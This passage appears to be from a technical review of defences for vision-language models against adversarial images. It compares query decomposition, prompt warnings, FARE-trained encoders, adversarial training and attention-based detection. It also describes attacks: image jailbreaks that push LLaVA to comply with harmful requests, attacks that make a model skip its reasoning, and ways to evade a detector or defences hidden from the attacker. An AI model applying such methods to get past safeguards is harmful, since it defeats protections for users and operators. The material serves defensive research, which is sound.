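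Cui and colleagues compared this method with simply asking LLaVA to name the main object. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Images | Plain question | Query decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, clean | 87.51 | 98.42 |
| COCO, normal PGD | 48.25 | 65.30 |
| COCO, strong APGD | 8.11 | 23.88 |
| ImageNet, clean | 28.10 | 90.62 |
| ImageNet, normal PGD | 10.34 | 58.52 |
| ImageNet, strong APGD | 4.72 | 27.16 |

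The comparison gives query decomposition an advantage, because it chose among 20 objects that always included the right one, while LLaVA could give any answer to the plain question. This restricted choice probably explains much of the improvement, since accuracy rose by more than 62 points even on ImageNet pictures that had not been attacked.

It is also unclear how much query decomposition reduces the damage from an attack. Normal PGD lowered accuracy on COCO by 33 points with the method and 39 without it. On ImageNet it lowered accuracy by 32 points with the method and only 18 without it, although the loss with the method was a smaller share of the starting accuracy. A fairer baseline would choose from the same 20 objects, and a second would ask the existence questions without the descriptions.

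Query decomposition did not reduce accuracy on clean images, but it needs 20 questions where the baseline needs one. It also cannot write a caption or answer an open question. Cui and colleagues computed every attack on the image encoder alone and included no demonstrations, so none of the attacks took the existence questions or the descriptions into account.

### Adding a warning or random text

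Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, tried a simpler change to the prompt, adding a short text before the request for a caption. One version told LLaVA to consider the image "being adversarially perturbed", and another said only that it "could be". For comparison, they used a string of random characters and an unrelated sentence about clouds over a forgotten city.

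They attacked 1,000 COCO images with 100 steps of APGD and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The CIDEr scores were:

| Added text | 7B, clean | 7B, attacked | 13B, clean | 13B, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119.02 | 12.54 | 123.71 | 6.98 |
| Image is perturbed | 64.11 | 54.05 | 122.10 | 114.65 |
| Image could be perturbed | 112.78 | 91.46 | 125.28 | 113.54 |
| Random characters | 120.90 | 94.61 | 120.49 | 111.69 |
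| Unrelated sentence | 108.00 | 88.45 | 120.72 | 111.13 |

The random characters worked about as well as the warnings, so the prompt evidently did not need to mention the attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that the model attends more to its inputs when they are hard to relate to each other. A simpler explanation is that the attack depended on the original prompt. The researchers seem to have computed each adversarial image with that prompt and reused it with the others, in which case any change of wording could disrupt the attack.

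On the 13-billion-parameter model, APGD did more damage than ordinary PGD under the original prompt but less under all four new prompts, which supports this explanation. The stronger attack may have fitted the image more closely to the original wording.

On clean images, the drop in score depended on the text and the model. Telling the smaller LLaVA that the image was perturbed nearly halved its caption score, while random characters did not lower it. The larger model lost at most about three points.

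For question answering, a version of the language model Mistral 7B rewrote the questions. Rephrasing alone raised the smaller LLaVA's accuracy under attack from 26.73 to 48.84 and lowered its clean accuracy from 70.00 to 68.30. Making the questions longer helped less and reduced clean accuracy to 57.14.

Two further versions, which supposedly warned about the attack, raised accuracy under attack to 50.68 and 49.95. However, the warning went to Mistral, whose task was still to write a longer question with the same meaning. LLaVA may never have received a warning, so these results provide little evidence about whether warnings work.

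None of these tests included demonstrations or an attack computed with the new text in the prompt. Malik and colleagues, who used a stronger attack, found that warnings and random text helped only slightly.

### Making the image encoder harder to mislead

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, changed the model instead of the prompt. They gave CLIP, the image encoder in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, a short period of extra training on altered images. Their method, called FARE, minimises this loss:

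$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \| \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x) \|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_{\text{org}}$ is the original encoder, $\phi$ is the encoder being trained, and $z$ is an altered version of the image $x$. Ten steps of PGD find a $z$ for which the output of $\phi$ is far from the output of $\phi_{\text{org}}$ for $x$. Training then adjusts the weights of $\phi$ to bring the two outputs closer together.

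The method is unsupervised, meaning it needs no labels or captions. Because the new encoder produces similar outputs to the old one on clean images, a developer can swap it into an existing model without retraining the language model. The extra training took two passes over ImageNet and about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

An earlier method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match altered ImageNet pictures with the right class names. This can distort the encoder's output for things outside those classes. TeCoA's loss also depends only on the direction of the output vector, so training can change the vector's length, which models such as LLaVA use.

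The following results are for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. Each cell gives the score on clean images, then the score under attack at 4/255. The number after each method's name is the budget used in training, in units of 1/255.

| Image encoder | COCO captions | TextVQA | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 / 3.1 | 37.1 / 0.0 | 74.5 / 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 4 | 88.3 / 35.3 | 20.7 / 9.3 | 63.2 / 31.7 |
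| FARE, 2 | 109.9 / 31.0 | 31.9 / 9.1 | 71.7 / 23.0 |
| FARE, 4 | 102.4 / 40.9 | 27.6 / 10.9 | 68.3 / 30.5 |

FARE kept more of LLaVA's ordinary ability than TeCoA did and usually resisted the attack at least as well. However, the FARE version trained at 4/255 lost about 11% of the clean caption score and a quarter of the accuracy on TextVQA, which contains questions about text in images. On POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if objects are present, the average F1 score fell from 84.5 to 76.3. The attack still removed more than half of the defended model's score on each of the three tasks in the table.

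These attacks were adaptive, because Schlarmann and colleagues computed them through the defended model. They also ran targeted attacks with six target texts on 25 images each, using 10,000 steps because 500 had been much less successful. At both 2/255 and 4/255, all 150 attempts succeeded with the original encoder and none succeeded with FARE trained at 4/255.

This is strong evidence of protection against small targeted changes, but it does not establish the claim in the paper's abstract that such attacks are "no longer possible". If the true success rate were 1%, 150 independent attempts would all fail about a fifth of the time. Yang and colleagues allowed changes of 16/255, four times the largest allowed in this test.

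Schlarmann and colleagues did use larger budgets in a test of jailbreaks, in which an altered image is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when the image was unaltered, 24 at a budget of 16/255 and 36 at 64/255. With FARE, the numbers were 13, 15 and 23. The protection extended beyond the training budget but weakened as the changes grew. The researchers call this test preliminary because a better attack might make the model comply more often.

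A robust encoder could plausibly help against the Contextual-Injection Attack, which changes pixels to alter the model's predictions at the image positions as well as its answer. The encoder processes every pixel first, so if its output changes less when the pixels change, the attacker has less influence over both. But this is an inference from tests of attacks that target only the model's output.

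It is also unclear how well FARE would protect against altered demonstrations. Schlarmann and colleagues tested it on OpenFlamingo, but they gave the model only some text as context, with no example images. In that test, FARE trained at 4/255 raised the COCO score under attack from 1.1 to 22.8 and lowered the clean score from 79.7 to 74.1. The FARE encoder would also process altered demonstrations, but the small changes it lets through could add up over five images.

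### Larger models, second encoders and full retraining

A larger language model does not seem to make up for a fragile image encoder. In experiments by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA scored 6.98 on COCO under the APGD attack, while the smaller version scored 12.54.

Adding a second encoder did not solve the problem either. In this test, the model combined the encoder DINOv2 with CLIP, and only the copy of the image that DINOv2 received was altered. At 8/255, the COCO score fell from 113.75 to 5.99. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, it fell from 125.94 to 25.23. An ordinary attacker would alter the image for both encoders, so this test was in one respect easier for the model than a real attack.

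More recent work goes beyond retraining CLIP. Malik and colleagues argue that FARE and two related methods, Sim-CLIP and AdPO, can gain only limited robustness because they must stay compatible with the original CLIP. Sim-CLIP also keeps its outputs close to CLIP's, while AdPO trains the encoder to prefer correct outputs on clean images and reject the outputs that altered images cause.

Malik and colleagues instead started with encoders that other researchers had trained on altered images from the beginning. To find out which would work with a language model, they learned a single matrix for each encoder that converts its output into CLIP's format, then attacked the result. Encoders trained on large collections of captioned web images kept much more of CLIP's ability to recognize new categories than those trained only on ImageNet.

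Under strong attacks, training LLaVA with the better encoders raised caption scores by an average of 28 CIDEr points and VQA accuracy by 11.7% compared with using encoders designed to fit into an existing model. Training the rest of LLaVA on altered images added another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3% in accuracy. The same training made an ordinary LLaVA worse on both clean and altered images, so it helped only when the encoder was already robust.

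The attacks on these retrained models used their weights and gradients, so this test was more demanding than the tests of the prompt changes. The method's main drawback is that it requires retraining the model, whereas FARE only replaces a component. The training and attacks used one image with one prompt, so the results do not show how the method would perform with altered demonstrations.

Malik and colleagues also tried applying strong random transformations to the image before an ordinary LLaVA processed it. This raised performance under attack from almost nothing to about the level of the robust models, and reduced performance on clean images only slightly. However, their attacker did not know about the transformations. One who did could average the loss over many transformed copies of the image, much as CrossMPI already does with rotated and blurred copies.

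### Training against an image editor

In *Dynamic Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Multimodal Large Language Models*, Bao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a broader kind of attack in training. Their attacker is an image-editing model that learns to change pictures so that a vision-language model answers wrongly. For example, it might add a canister near a phone and a bottle, causing the vision-language model to misjudge where the phone is.

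The editor and the defender, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, take turns learning. The editor gets a reward of 1 if the defender answers wrongly twice in a row, 0.2 if the edit is valid but fails to mislead the defender, and 0 if the edit changes the objects in the question too much. The defender then trains on edited pictures that its previous version answered correctly between three and seven times out of ten, which leaves out the easiest and hardest cases.

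After three rounds, the defender's accuracy rose from 71.01% to 80.25% on VStar, a test of fine visual detail, and from 64.12% to 72.38% on HRBench-4K, which uses high-resolution pictures. Training on unedited pictures alone raised accuracy to 74.79% on VStar and 71.75% on HRBench-4K, so the editing accounts for more than half of the gain on VStar but less than a tenth on HRBench-4K.

The method had no visible cost on ordinary tasks. Accuracy rose slightly on all five general benchmarks, including from 67.71% to 70.07% on RealWorldQA.

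The tests provide little evidence about adversarial images in the sense used here. VStar and HRBench contain difficult pictures, but no attacker altered them to mislead the trained model. Bao and colleagues show one example in which the editor learned to make nearly invisible pixel changes, but they do not measure accuracy under a bounded pixel attack or test demonstrations. The attacker adapts throughout training but is not used in the final evaluation.

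Training against one kind of change may not protect against another. *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* (2026) describes a method that perturbs the instruction's embeddings while Qwen2.5-VL-7B learns from rewards for its answers. This made the model more robust to reworded prompts, but the training had to include altered images to make it robust to those as well. Perturbing both inputs was only marginally better on reworded prompts than perturbing the text alone.

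### Reasoning before the answer

A model can also create its own context. If it reasons step by step before it answers, the reasoning becomes part of what it reads when it writes the answer. For reasoning $r$ and answer $y$, the probability of the complete output is

$$P(r, y \mid x, p) = P(r \mid x, p) \; P(y \mid r, x, p)$$

An ordinary output-only attack makes a wrong answer likely immediately after the prompt. If the model first describes the picture, for example as two animals with woolly coats, the answer comes after a different context, and the attack may fail.

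*Stop Reasoning!* (2024) found that step-by-step reasoning gave models some extra protection against existing attacks. It then described an attack that changes the image so that the model skips the reasoning and answers directly, which removed much of that protection.

An attacker could also keep the reasoning but make it false, so that the final answer follows from a wrong description. The VMA attack shows that pixel changes can determine a long sequence of output tokens when the attacker knows the prompt. Reasoning therefore protects less well than a trusted description from outside, because the altered image also influences the reasoning. Reasoning also makes every answer longer and slower, including answers about clean images.

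### Detecting an altered image with an unrelated question

Another defence tries to detect the attack. *PIP* (2024) describes a detector that asks the vision-language model a simple yes-or-no question unrelated to the picture, then examines the model's attention pattern rather than its answer.

These patterns differed so clearly between clean and altered images that a linear classifier, which weighs and adds up the attention values, could separate them. This worked even with a randomly chosen probe question. The method leaves the original prompt and the model's weights unchanged, so it does not directly worsen answers about clean images. However, it requires an extra question for each image, and a false alarm would block or delay a harmless picture.

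An attacker who knew about the detector could add a term to the loss that keeps the attention pattern close to the clean image's. LAMP already changes attention patterns by altering pixels, although it pushes them away from the clean ones. Choosing the probe question at random would make the attacker's task harder, because one image would have to look normal under many questions. *PIP* would also need testing on prompts with demonstrations, where the extra images could change the attention pattern even without an attack.

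### When the attacker plans for the added text

Suppose a defence adds a text $c$ to the user's prompt $p$. An encoder-only attacker chooses pixel changes that damage the encoder's output $E$, without considering either text:

$$\delta_{\text{fixed}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max} \; L_{\text{enc}}\big(E(x+\delta)\big)$$

An adaptive attacker includes the whole model and the added text:

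$$\delta_{\text{adaptive}} = \underset{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max} \; L\big(f(x+\delta, [c, p]), y\big)$$

where $L$ measures how unlikely the correct answer $y$ becomes. Both attackers have the same budget, so the adaptive attacker could always choose the first attacker's image. The best adaptive image must therefore raise this loss at least as much, although a poor search might fail to find it.

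An encoder-only attacker may settle for an image that resembles nothing in particular, so the model can still answer correctly from the text. An adaptive attacker would instead look for an image that resembles another object and so conflicts with the text.

The BLIP-2 results from Cui and colleagues fit this account, since the images that most disrupted the encoder were not the ones that best misled the model despite the accompanying text.

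If the model copied its answer only from the added text, even an adaptive attacker could not succeed, but the model would also copy from a false description.

A non-adaptive test can greatly exaggerate how well a defence works, as the results for Robust CLIP show. Schlarmann and colleagues took images built to attack the ordinary LLaVA at 4/255 and gave them to LLaVA with the FARE encoder trained at 2/255. The defended model scored 115.5 on COCO captions, about the same as an undefended model scores on clean images. When they built the images against the defended model itself, its score was 31.0.

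A developer could try to keep the added text secret or choose it at random. The attacker would then have to optimize the average loss over many possible texts:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_{c} \Big[ L\big(f(x+\delta, [c, p]), y\big) \Big]$$

Cross-prompt attacks such as CroPA and QAVA already do something similar, so they would be a natural test of the random strings and rephrased questions that Bhagwatkar and colleagues used.

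Researchers could run the missing tests with public models. To test the Contextual-Injection Attack, they could put the FARE encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and compute all three attack losses through it, at perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. To test altered demonstrations, they could repeat Schlarmann and Hein's four-shot experiment on OpenFlamingo with the same encoder, altering first only the query image and then all five images. They would need to run the targeted attacks for thousands of steps.
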